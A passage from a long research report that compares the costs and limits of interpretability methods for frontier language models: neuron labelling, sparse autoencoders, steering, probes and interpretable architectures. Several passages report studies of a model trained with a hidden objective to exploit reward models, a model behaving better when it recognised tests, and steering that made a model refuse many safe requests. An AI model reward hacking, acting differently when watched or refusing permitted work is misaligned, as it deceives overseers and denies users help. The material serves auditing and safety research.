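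Neurons may be adequate for circuit tracing too. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons gave as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and they built a complete circuit-tracing pipeline on the neurons. A circuit of neurons therefore need not take longer to read than a circuit of features.

### Larger models and unusual text

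Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and leave out part of it. Each layer has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire removed none of its neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, or 7.8%, but about 18% of all active neurons, including those in the shared expert. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

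The same study covers 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Within each family of conventional models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
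| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons, nearly three times Goodfire's headline share. Even if the share fell to 10% in the reference model, 640,000 neurons would matter on each token. A circuit for one prediction can be much smaller, but a complete account of even one token would be far more than a person could read.

Mixture-of-experts models may also look more readable than they are. If the router sends an expert mostly computer code, the expert's neurons will seem to specialise in code. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This check has not yet covered the model Goodfire studied.

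The choice of text also matters because safety researchers mostly worry about what a model does in unusual situations, where a description that works on ordinary text may fail. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A useful description should also let a researcher predict the model's behaviour better than they could from the prompt alone. These tests would cost little compared with writing the descriptions.

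### What reading neurons would save

The reference model has 6.4 million neurons with two poles each, which makes 12.8 million poles to describe. The comparison below is with dictionaries of 100 million features on every layer. It uses the cost of the cheapest training run and the per-item labelling prices from EleutherAI's pipeline and Kimi K3.

| | Dictionaries on all layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
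| Items to label | 10 billion | 12.8 million |
| Training | $32 million | none |
| Finding examples in 10 billion tokens | $5 million | $9,800 |
| Labelling with simple prompts | $9 million to $150 million | $11,000 to $190,000 |

Storing forty 64-token excerpts for each pole also takes far less space, about 200 gigabytes compared with 32 petabytes for every layer's activations on the same text.

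Most of the remaining cost is for agents. Tigges and colleagues' agents ran experiments on each neuron, which takes far more computation than a single prompt. No cost per neuron is available, so this estimate assumes that an agent running on Kimi K3 processes 500,000 tokens per pole. Each pole would then cost 16 cents at 50% efficiency or 75 cents at 11%, and the whole reference model would cost between $2.1 million and $9.5 million. Neurons would still be much cheaper than dictionaries, since the agents would have to cost about $2.50 per pole to match the cost of training the dictionaries alone.

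The saving is much less certain for mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K3 has about 250 million neurons, so using agents at the same rate would cost between $80 million and $370 million. A company with such a model would probably use simple prompts for most neurons and agents only for those that matter in an investigation.

A dictionary of ten billion features could distinguish many more concepts than 12.8 million neuron poles. A rare concept may appear only as a combination of neurons that no individual label describes. Labelling MLP neurons also leaves out attention, so a laboratory that wants to know how information moves between positions has to pay for other tools.

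Nobody has yet published a detailed demonstration on a leading proprietary model. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but the measurements from Tigges and colleagues come from a model with about a thirtieth as many active parameters. Shone and Dunlap also used open-weight models. A frontier laboratory could repeat the basic sparsity test on its own model with little compute, since the test requires only forward passes. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

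## Accuracy and usefulness lost when a dictionary stands in for the model

A dictionary that only observes a model does not change the model's answers, so a company that plans only to monitor its model does not need to budget for lost performance. The published figures for lost performance come from replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and from steering, which means adjusting the strength of chosen features to change the model's behaviour.

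### Converting added error into compute

Researchers usually measure the loss from replacement as added error, the increase in the model's average prediction error when they insert the dictionary's reconstructions at one layer. With an added error of 0.08, the model typically gives the correct token about 8% less probability.

It is hard to tell from such a number whether the damage is serious, so some researchers compare it with the damage from setting all the layer's activations to zero. By that measure, the 16-million-feature dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 recovers 98.2% of the lost performance. But setting the activations to zero wrecks the model. If zeroing them raised the error by 5, the dictionary would still raise it by 0.09, which is large for a frontier model.

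Gao and colleagues therefore prefer to measure how much compute it would take to train a model with the same error from scratch. With their dictionary inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. In the reference case, a model that cost $164 million to train would then perform like one that cost about $16 million.

The conversion requires a curve that relates prediction error to training compute. A laboratory can fit one to its own smaller models. Outsiders can get a rough idea from the curve that DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model:

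error = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

For the reference model, with N = 300 billion parameters and D = 54 trillion training tokens, the curve gives an error of 1.80. Cutting the training compute to a tenth, by dividing both N and D by about 3.2, raises the error to 1.85. An added error of only about 0.05 would therefore cancel the benefit of nine tenths of the reference model's training compute.

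The same added error cancels the benefit of a larger share of training compute in a better model. By this curve, an added error of 0.08 would make Gemma 2 9B perform like a model trained with about 19% of its compute, and the reference model like one trained with about 3%. The curve comes from older models and different text, so these percentages are rough. The pattern should hold more generally, because each further reduction in error takes more compute than the last.

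### Measurements on newer models

More recent studies usually report the added error without converting it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured it for nine open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their dictionaries were small, with four times as many features as the model's width and 64 active features per token. These are the results for the four largest models:

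| Model | Added error, ordinary dictionary | Added error, corrected dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.080 | 0.078 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.238 | 0.213 |

The correction deals with the unusually large activations that also caused problems in low-precision training. In many models, these activations put most of a layer's variation along a single direction, so a dictionary can score very well by reconstructing that direction and little else. On Qwen2.5 7B, the ordinary dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the main direction. Delisle and Tan removed the main direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This takes almost no extra compute. It reduced the added error by 44% on Qwen, but by less than 11% on every other model.

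A buyer should therefore ask for the added error as well as the share of variation explained. The figures in the table can't show how a large dictionary would affect a frontier model, since the dictionaries had only about 14,000 to 16,000 features. Each figure also covers only one layer. Inserting dictionaries at every layer would probably cause a much larger loss, because errors from earlier layers would carry into later ones.

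### Recovering part of the loss with fine-tuning

Part of the added error arises because ordinary dictionary training treats all errors in the activations alike, although some affect the model's predictions much more than others. A team can instead train the dictionary to preserve the predictions, but this means running the rest of the model at every training step.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained dictionaries in the ordinary way until the last 25 million tokens, then on a combination of reconstruction error and change in the model's predictions. This reduced the error the dictionaries added to those predictions by 20 to 50% on two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. In most cases it worked at least as well as using the combined target throughout training.

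Fine-tuning on 25 million tokens would probably be too little for the 16-million-feature dictionary in the reference case. Using 400 million tokens, 1% of the original 40 billion, would take about 1,200 H100 hours and cost $3,600, compared with $240,000 for the main run. Suppose the dictionary had the same effect as the one in GPT-4, and fine-tuning removed 20 to 50% of the added error. By the Chinchilla curve, the model with the dictionary inserted would then match one trained with 15 to 28% of the original compute, compared with 10% without fine-tuning.

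That is a good return on $3,600, but it may not make the features more useful. Karvonen also tested how well features match known concepts and how cleanly researchers can use them to change a model's behaviour. Some scores improved and others fell, depending on the test and the type of dictionary. Small adjustments elsewhere, such as extra weights added to the language model, recovered much of the same loss, and combining them with fine-tuning helped little more. Much of the recovered error may therefore come from a simple mismatch that has little to do with which concepts the dictionary has found. Google DeepMind used the fine-tuning method for only a few of the dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, according to McDougall and colleagues.

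For a company that never serves customers from the reconstruction, the added error matters mainly as a sign of how much the dictionary misses. If GPT-4 loses the equivalent of 90% of its compute, the dictionary leaves out a lot of what makes GPT-4 better than a much smaller model, and that may include what a safety team wants to find.

### Damage from steering

Steering can harm a model even without reconstruction error. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more dangerous requests. From the features active when the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, they picked the one that most reliably increased refusals and fixed it at a high value on every token. They added the reconstruction error back to the activations, so any loss came from the steering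 itself.

| | No steering | Safety instruction in the prompt | Feature set to 10 | Feature set to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58% | 70% | 91% | 96% |
| Safe requests refused | 6% | 18% | 41% | 68% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69% | 68% | 59% | 36% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83% | 84% | 70% | 36% |

Steering worked much better than the instruction at getting the model to refuse unsafe requests, but it greatly lowered the model's benchmark scores. Its MMLU score of 36% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The model did not refuse any of the benchmark questions, so refusals cannot explain the lower scores. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the refusal feature is entangled with the model's general abilities.

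The damage from steering varies widely between features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a small test in which researchers separately amplified three features in Gemma 3 12B that seemed related to reasoning. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% or 13.6%, depending on the feature. By contrast, *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) reports that steering seven models with emotion features changed no score on four general benchmarks by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A company can't assume that a feature is safe to steer because others were, so it should run its usual benchmarks for each feature and steering strength.

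Better methods may reduce the harm. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes dictionaries in which a feature can be negative as well as positive, so that one feature can represent a concept and its opposite. Steering with ordinary dictionaries improved safety scores but reduced general knowledge, and steering with the new type reduced it less.

Choosing features more carefully also helps. In AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark, a language model judges whether steered answers are fluent, follow the instruction and include a chosen concept. Dictionaries originally did poorly on it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) matched features to topics using the tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With features chosen this way, dictionaries did nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of extra weights.

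Asking the model to mention the concept still worked better than either method. The improved method also needs labelled examples, which removes one of the main reasons to use a dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products. Researchers can use it to confirm that a feature affects the behaviour its label describes. A company building a product should normally try a prompt first, since a prompt takes almost no effort to write.

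### Dictionaries against plain probes

Using a dictionary only to monitor the model avoids these losses, but a plain probe can monitor a model too. Running the reference model over 10,000 labelled passages to train a probe costs about $10 in compute, while a 16-million-feature dictionary for one layer costs $240,000. The dictionary would have to be noticeably better at some important task to justify the extra cost.

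In a project reported in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionary features help a probe with the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B. A probe trained on features might have an advantage because it could rely on a few meaningful concepts instead of accidental patterns in the training examples. The researchers used about 4,000 requests for training and 3,850 from different datasets for the final test. Some training requests contained jailbreaks, and the final test used jailbreaks that the probes had never seen. It also included requests that looked harmful but were not, such as an instruction to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

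The researchers scored each probe by how often it rated a harmful request above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The plain probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on the new requests. Probes that used a single feature could not fit the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features did well on familiar data but clearly worse than the plain probe on the new requests, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the dictionaries further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

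The researchers also connected these results to reconstruction error by training a plain probe on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The probe's score fell by 0.048 on the new requests and by 0.002 on familiar data. The dictionary had discarded some of the information the probe needed, and the loss became obvious only on unfamiliar requests.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested dictionaries on 113 classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another, so their findings don't depend on a single task that might have suited dictionaries badly. For each task, they used separate validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods, such as logistic regression. They then added dictionary probes to the options and checked whether the final test scores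 improved.

The dictionary probes won the validation round on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers also tried conditions in which they thought dictionaries should help:

- With as few as two training examples, or with one class making up only 5% of the data, adding dictionary probes brought no meaningful improvement.
- When the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels at random, a dictionary probe did no better on average than logistic regression.
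- On eight tasks with altered test data, for example in another language, logistic regression usually coped better with the change.

Dictionary size made little difference to these probes across a range from 16,000 to 1 million features. A buyer who only wants better classifiers would therefore probably gain little from a larger dictionary.

Both projects used dictionaries from 2024, so newer ones might do better. Dictionary probes did have a slight advantage in at least one Anthropic study, on biology-related misuse, which Smith and colleagues mention. The advantage arose because the probes could use each feature's strongest response anywhere in the request. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a plain probe that learns which parts of the text matter could match that kind of gain. In a later post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers report that dictionaries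 repeatedly looked promising until the team made a serious effort to find a strong alternative.

Google DeepMind's team responded by giving basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues thought the field had probably invested too much in them, but still saw a use for dictionaries in investigating unexplained behaviour. The team's later Gemma Scope 2 fits that view. McDougall and colleagues list debugging strange behaviour and searching for hidden goals among its intended uses, and say they are less excited about new dictionary designs.

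### Finding problems that nobody has labelled

Dictionaries have been most helpful when researchers did not know what they were looking for. For example, when Smith and colleagues looked at which features differed most between their harmful and harmless training requests, one of the best at separating them responded to question marks. The harmless set included questions, but every harmful request was an instruction. A probe trained on this data could have scored well by detecting questions. The researchers fixed this and similar flaws before running the comparison, so the plain probes also benefited from the dictionary.

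They doubt that they would have noticed the problem with probes alone, except by reading the data themselves. Kantamneni and colleagues did find similar flaws without a dictionary, by looking at which passages from a large body of text a plain probe responded to most strongly. Because the flaw is in the data, a free dictionary for a small open model can also reveal it, so a company doesn't need one for its own frontier model.

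Finding a problem in the model itself is a harder test. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that they had trained a model to have a hidden objective. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed.

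This is good evidence that access to more than a model's answers helps an auditor, but weaker evidence that dictionaries help, because the successful teams also had the training data. Shone and Dunlap's results with neurons suggest that some audits may not need a dictionary, at least when the auditor can compare a fine-tuned model with its base version.

Anthropic has also used dictionaries in checks before a release. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with that model in September 2025, describes a search for features that had become more active during later training. Some concerned fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model was getting better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers suppressed such features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good behaviour there may have depended partly on recognising that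 they were tests. Suppressing features is a form of steering, so such an experiment needs to compare the result with the effect of suppressing unrelated features.

These successes are compatible with the dictionaries' poor results against probes, because a probe needs labels to learn from. Both comparisons used tasks that came with labels, which gave the probes an advantage. In the audit and the release check, the researchers had no labels because they did not yet know what the problem was. A dictionary gave them a list of candidates to investigate, which could be useful even if many of its features were imprecise.

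The two methods also work well in sequence. Once a dictionary has revealed an unexpected behaviour, a team can collect examples of it, train a plain probe on them and use the probe for routine monitoring. The team then needs the dictionary only for occasional investigations. It doesn't need a dictionary for problems it can already describe, such as requests for help with weapons.

For those investigations, a positive finding is much more useful than a negative one. If a feature leads auditors to a hidden objective, they can confirm it with other tests, and it hardly matters what else the dictionary misses. But the model may still be deceptive if they search every label for deception and find nothing, because the relevant concept may be too rare to have a feature or may be part of what the reconstruction leaves out. To find out how much to trust a negative finding, a laboratory could hide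 known problems in test copies of its model and count how many its auditors find with and without the dictionary.

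## Models built to be interpretable and what they give up

An interpretable architecture avoids reconstruction error because researchers read the same parts that produce the answers. But the model performs worse than a conventional one, or needs more compute to match it.

Published penalties for building an interpretable model range from almost nothing to a thousandfold increase in compute. Designs with small penalties leave most of the model's computation as hard to follow as in an ordinary model.

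### Training with nearly all weights at zero

In an ordinary model, every neuron can read from and write to every coordinate of the residual stream, so a concept can be spread over thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI models in which most weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest, about 1 in 1,000 is nonzero. At that proportion, a neuron in a model as wide as the reference case would read from about 16 coordinates instead of 16,000.

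Training starts with an ordinary model. After each step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It gradually keeps fewer weights over the first half of training. Most of the models had 8 layers, a width of 2,048 and a context of only 256 tokens, and they learned from Python code.

To find out what this made readable, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it:

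1. The program gives every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where the model reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream.
2. It freezes each switched-off node at its average activation.
3. It adjusts the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on, until it has the smallest circuit with an error of 0.15. At that error, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 86%.

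The nonzero weights between the remaining nodes are the circuit's edges. Circuits from sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. That value determines which mark the model writes there.

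Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. The team realised that a long list would dilute this average and correctly predicted that the model would close nested lists with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The explanation is better supported than a merely plausible label would be, because it predicted an error that the researchers had not yet seen.

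Each of the three circuits examined took about a researcher-day to read closely. Searching for good pruning settings also took 256 runs for each combination of model and task.

Setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. However, the team has not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the reference model has 300 billion parameters.

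### What better software could recover

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable capability, both to train and to answer each customer's request. A sparse model as capable as the reference model would therefore take 10^28 to 10^29 operations to train, at a cost of $16 billion to $164 billion.

Much of this compute goes on multiplying by zero. GPUs do most of their arithmetic in tensor cores, which load a block of neighbouring numbers and multiply the whole block at once. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered at random, a block of 128 by 128 weights contains about 16 nonzero weights. Almost no block is all zeros, so the GPU can rarely skip one.

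The other units on the chip can skip individual zeros, but on an H100 they can do only about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with about 989 trillion in the tensor cores. In the team's tests, these units were faster overall than the tensor cores only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

Skipping 999 of every 1,000 multiplications on units that are 16 times slower would make inference on the sparsest models about 60 times faster, if moving the data took no extra time. The inference penalty would then fall to between about 2 and 16 times. This is a best case, because fetching scattered numbers from memory is slow.

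Training would benefit much less. Of the 6 operations per parameter per token, 2 compute the change to each weight by multiplying two arrays that are not sparse. Even if the other 4 took no time, training would be only three times as fast. During the first half of training, the model also has too many nonzero weights for skipping the zeros to help much. Together, these limits reduce the possible speedup to about 1.5 times, which would leave a training penalty of roughly 70 to 700 times.

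Saving more compute would require changing the training method. The team found that a much faster transition to sparse weights gave a similar final error, so the compute used in the first half of training may be avoidable. A program might also approximate the weight changes by computing only those likely to matter. Many neurons in the current models are dead, an inefficiency that better training could reduce.

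New hardware would help only up to a point. A chip for scattered weights needs wiring that can connect any number to any arithmetic unit, and that wiring takes up space that a chip for ordinary matrices can use for more arithmetic. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues conclude that sparse models will never match the efficiency of ordinary ones and are unlikely to reach frontier capability.

They hope instead to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, so a sparse equivalent would take 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 operations and cost $50 million to $500 million. Modern data and training methods should reduce that cost, but it would still be very large for a research model.

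### Bridges to an ordinary model

A company could keep selling its ordinary model and use a sparse model only to study it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tested this approach by training a sparse model with "bridges" to an existing ordinary model. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the ordinary model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back. There is a bridge before each attention layer and each MLP.

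Training rewards combinations of the ordinary and sparse models that match the ordinary model's own prediction. For example, the ordinary model might run the first few layers, a bridge convert the activations, and the sparse model run the remaining layers.

In one test with 4-layer models, the researchers found the part of the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark. They changed it from double to single and sent the change across a bridge to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

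With bridges, customers still use the ordinary model, so they lose no performance. The company still has to train the sparse model but runs it only for investigations. To reduce the cost further, the team suggests covering only a narrow set of texts, such as those involving deception or refusal. Nobody has shown that bridges work on a large model.

### Whether the circuits are faithful

In 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. But several tests suggested that pruning can produce a circuit that the full model does not use.

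The clearest test used a nonsense task. The full model had learned to follow a man's name with "he" and a woman's with "she". The researcher instead searched for a circuit that would write "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.

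In another task, the model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people named in a sentence. The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced a good enough circuit, and many of these used the shortcut. The circuits that did failed completely when both people had the same gender, while the full model gave the correct pronoun a probability of 81%.

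These results count against the pruning method rather than sparse training. The replication also set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average value, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Still, a small circuit that performs well is not enough evidence for a safety case. An auditor should also check that it fails where the full model fails, as the OpenAI team did with long lists.

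Weights can be read directly, without pruning. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 ICML paper, describes a system in which a language model writes a short account of when a weight matters and then tests that account on new text. It found 17 to 35% of nonzero weights interpretable in two sparse models, compared with 5 to 9% in two ordinary ones. This test is harder than explaining one task because the accounts have to hold across the whole training distribution. Most nonzero weights remain unexplained even in the models designed to be readable.

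Another approach makes an existing model sparse without retraining it. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones. Each unit between the two factors reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. The method needed less than 1% of the data used to train an equally accurate transcoder, and it produced circuits with fewer connections.

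In the largest test, on Qwen3.5-27B, the team replaced only one matrix. They replaced all the attention and MLP matrices only in the small GPT-2, and had to fine-tune the result because the errors added up. The method avoids the training penalty but brings back the approximation error that sparse training was meant to prevent.

### Concept bottlenecks and Steerling-8B

A concept bottleneck forces a model's predictions through a layer of named concepts. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B is the best-known language model of this type. It has 8 billion parameters, far more than any weight-sparse model, and generates text by filling in masked tokens in blocks instead of strictly one at a time.

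Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. Most of the model is an ordinary transformer. Just before the output, a concept module rewrites the final activation vector as a sum:

final vector = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

The 33,732 known concepts have human-readable names and are labeled in the training text. The model learns the 101,196 discovered concepts by itself. The remainder is whatever the concepts don't capture. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so each possible token's score is exactly the sum of one contribution from each active concept and one from the remainder. At most 160 concepts are active at once.

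This makes the last step of the computation readable. It does not show how the earlier layers computed which concepts applied, so if the processing that led the model to deceive a user happened in those layers, the module might show only the topics of the deceptive answer. Concepts account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions, but that figure includes discovered concepts, which make up three quarters of the list and have no label from the training data.

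The names are also imperfect. When a language model rated how well each known concept's name matches the tokens the concept promotes, the average was 3.8 out of 5. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, argues that training on labels may make a model look interpretable even if the named concepts don't affect its decisions. Because of the exact sum, removing a concept does change the scores, which partly addresses this objection. But the concept's vector may still carry more than the meaning in its name.

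After the main training run, steering had a lower combined score than prompting, 1.02 compared with 1.16. Adding a concept's vector brought the concept into the text more strongly than a prompt did, but the writing got worse, and about a third of the concepts never became active. Further training that included steering examples raised the steering score to 1.15, about the same as prompting's earlier score.

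### How much Steerling-8B gives up

Under the paper's formula, the concept module uses about 1.8 × 10^9 operations per training token in Steerling-8B, or 3% of the total. With the same number of concepts, it would add 0.4% to the reference model's training compute, or about $600,000. Labelling the reference model's 54 trillion training tokens with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the size Guide Labs used, would cost about $100,000 more at 50% efficiency.

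The full penalty is harder to measure, since a model with a concept module may also learn less from each operation. An earlier company report, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), compared models with and without the module at three sizes and found that they performed nearly the same. The report called the module a "fixed tax". But Guide Labs has not published an 8-billion-parameter model that is identical except for the module, so nobody can measure the penalty directly at that size.

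Comparisons with other companies' models cannot replace this test. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for Meta's LLaMA2 7B and 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Madsen and colleagues point out that the models they compared it with used 2 to 16 times as much compute as it did. The models also differ in their data and design, so the concept module may explain all, some or none of the gap in scores.

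The team's forecasts are too imprecise to settle the matter, because they could easily miss a twofold compute penalty. Their curve from smaller models predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual error was 2.72. Under their simple power law for this design, in which error falls as compute to the power −0.072, that difference corresponds to about a 1.8-fold difference in training compute.

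Tests of the remainder give some indication of what a stricter design would lose. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), which announced the model, reported that removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But in tests on models of about a billion parameters, training without a remainder reduced capability enough that the team kept it. A design that sends everything through concepts would therefore probably be noticeably less capable, though Guide Labs has not expressed the loss in compute.

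### Experts as readable parts

Mixture-of-experts models may offer some readability at no extra cost, because companies already use them to save compute. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared neurons in 12 models, some with experts and some without. For each of 58 concepts, they looked for a single neuron that could detect it. Neurons in experts detected the concepts better, and their advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token.

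The test probably favours expert models. The researchers picked the best expert for each concept and tested it only on tokens that the router had already sent to it. inneratom-ai's clustering test showed that testing neurons on sorted text can make them look more selective than they are.

Whole experts may also be useful units of analysis. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) examined three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and found that most dictionary features were driven by one or two experts. Experts specialised in narrow subjects within broader fields such as computing and mathematics. The analysis still required a dictionary for each layer.

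Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) redesigned the experts to be easier to interpret. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, they built MoE-X, in which most neurons in an expert are inactive on any given token and the router tends to choose experts with few active neurons. They trained models of two sizes, the larger with eight experts of 354 million parameters each, and compared them with ordinary mixture-of-experts models of the same size.

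On one standard set of web text, the smaller MoE-X had a perplexity (another measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for the ordinary model. The larger MoE-X had 14.8, compared with 15.4. By the Chinchilla curve, the smaller model would need about 1.4 times as much compute to match its ordinary counterpart, while the larger one did as well as an ordinary model with about 1.4 times its compute. Results on three other sets were also mixed, so there is no clear penalty at this scale.

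Yang and colleagues also tested older ideas on models that learned to predict chess moves. Chess is useful because researchers know the position on the board and can check whether neurons represent it.

| Design | Prediction error | Share of board facts captured by neurons (score from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.213 | 0.36 |
| Softmax linear units | 0.216 | 0.31 |
| Many small experts (PEER) | 0.214 | 0.32 |
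| Many small experts (Monet, better version) | 0.210 | 0.31 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.42 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.43 |

Anthropic introduced softmax linear units in 2022. These units change the MLP so that strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones, which should discourage a model from spreading concepts over many neurons. In the chess test, however, the model with these units had slightly less readable neurons than the ordinary model.

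Monet and PEER, which use very large numbers of tiny experts, also scored below the ordinary model. Yang and colleagues suspect that the shortcut these designs use to choose among experts stops the experts from working independently. The test comes from the developers of a competing design and covers only chess, but it gives good reason to ask for measurements before paying for an architecture that should be readable in theory.

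### The penalties on one scale

The fairest way to compare these designs is by how much compute each needs to match an ordinary model's performance. A company racing its competitors will also care about the delay caused by needing more compute. The last column applies each design's compute penalty to the $164 million cost of training the reference model.

| Design | What becomes readable | Largest model tested | Compute for equal performance | Cost of the reference model |
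|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Complete circuits for simple tasks | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times | $16 billion to $164 billion |
| Concept bottleneck | Concepts behind each output token | 8 billion parameters | At least 1.03 times at 8 billion parameters, full penalty unmeasured | At least $165 million |
| MoE-X | More of the individual neurons | 8 experts of 354 million parameters | 0.7 to 1.4 times | $115 million to $230 million |
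| Ordinary mixture of experts | Some neurons and the subjects of experts | At least 47 billion parameters | No penalty | $164 million or less |

For the concept bottleneck, the last column uses the 0.4% overhead calculated for the reference model. The figures for the other designs are based on the assumption that their penalties stay the same at frontier scale, which is doubtful.

### Why the penalty may change at frontier scale

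As with dictionaries, recovering the same loss in accuracy takes more compute in a better model. Suppose a design always raises prediction error by 1%. The Chinchilla curve implies that a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens would need about 1.2 times its original compute to compensate. The reference model would need about 3.2 times its original compute, or an extra $360 million.

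Large runs can also reveal problems that small tests miss. Guide Labs chose its masking schedule, which determines how many tokens the model has to fill in, after a test on a model with about a billion parameters. In the full run, the schedule became too difficult and benchmark scores fell. Late in that run, known and discovered concepts also began to overlap, which the smaller tests had not shown. The company had to pay for further training, which repaired much of the damage.

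The number of concepts may also have to grow. Madsen and colleagues expect the concept module to account for less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters if the number of known concepts stays at 33,732. Each known concept takes as much compute per token as a dictionary feature, and the module trains on all of the model's text. The reference model would need about 11% more training compute with a million known concepts, and about 170% more with 16 million, the size of the GPT-4 dictionary.

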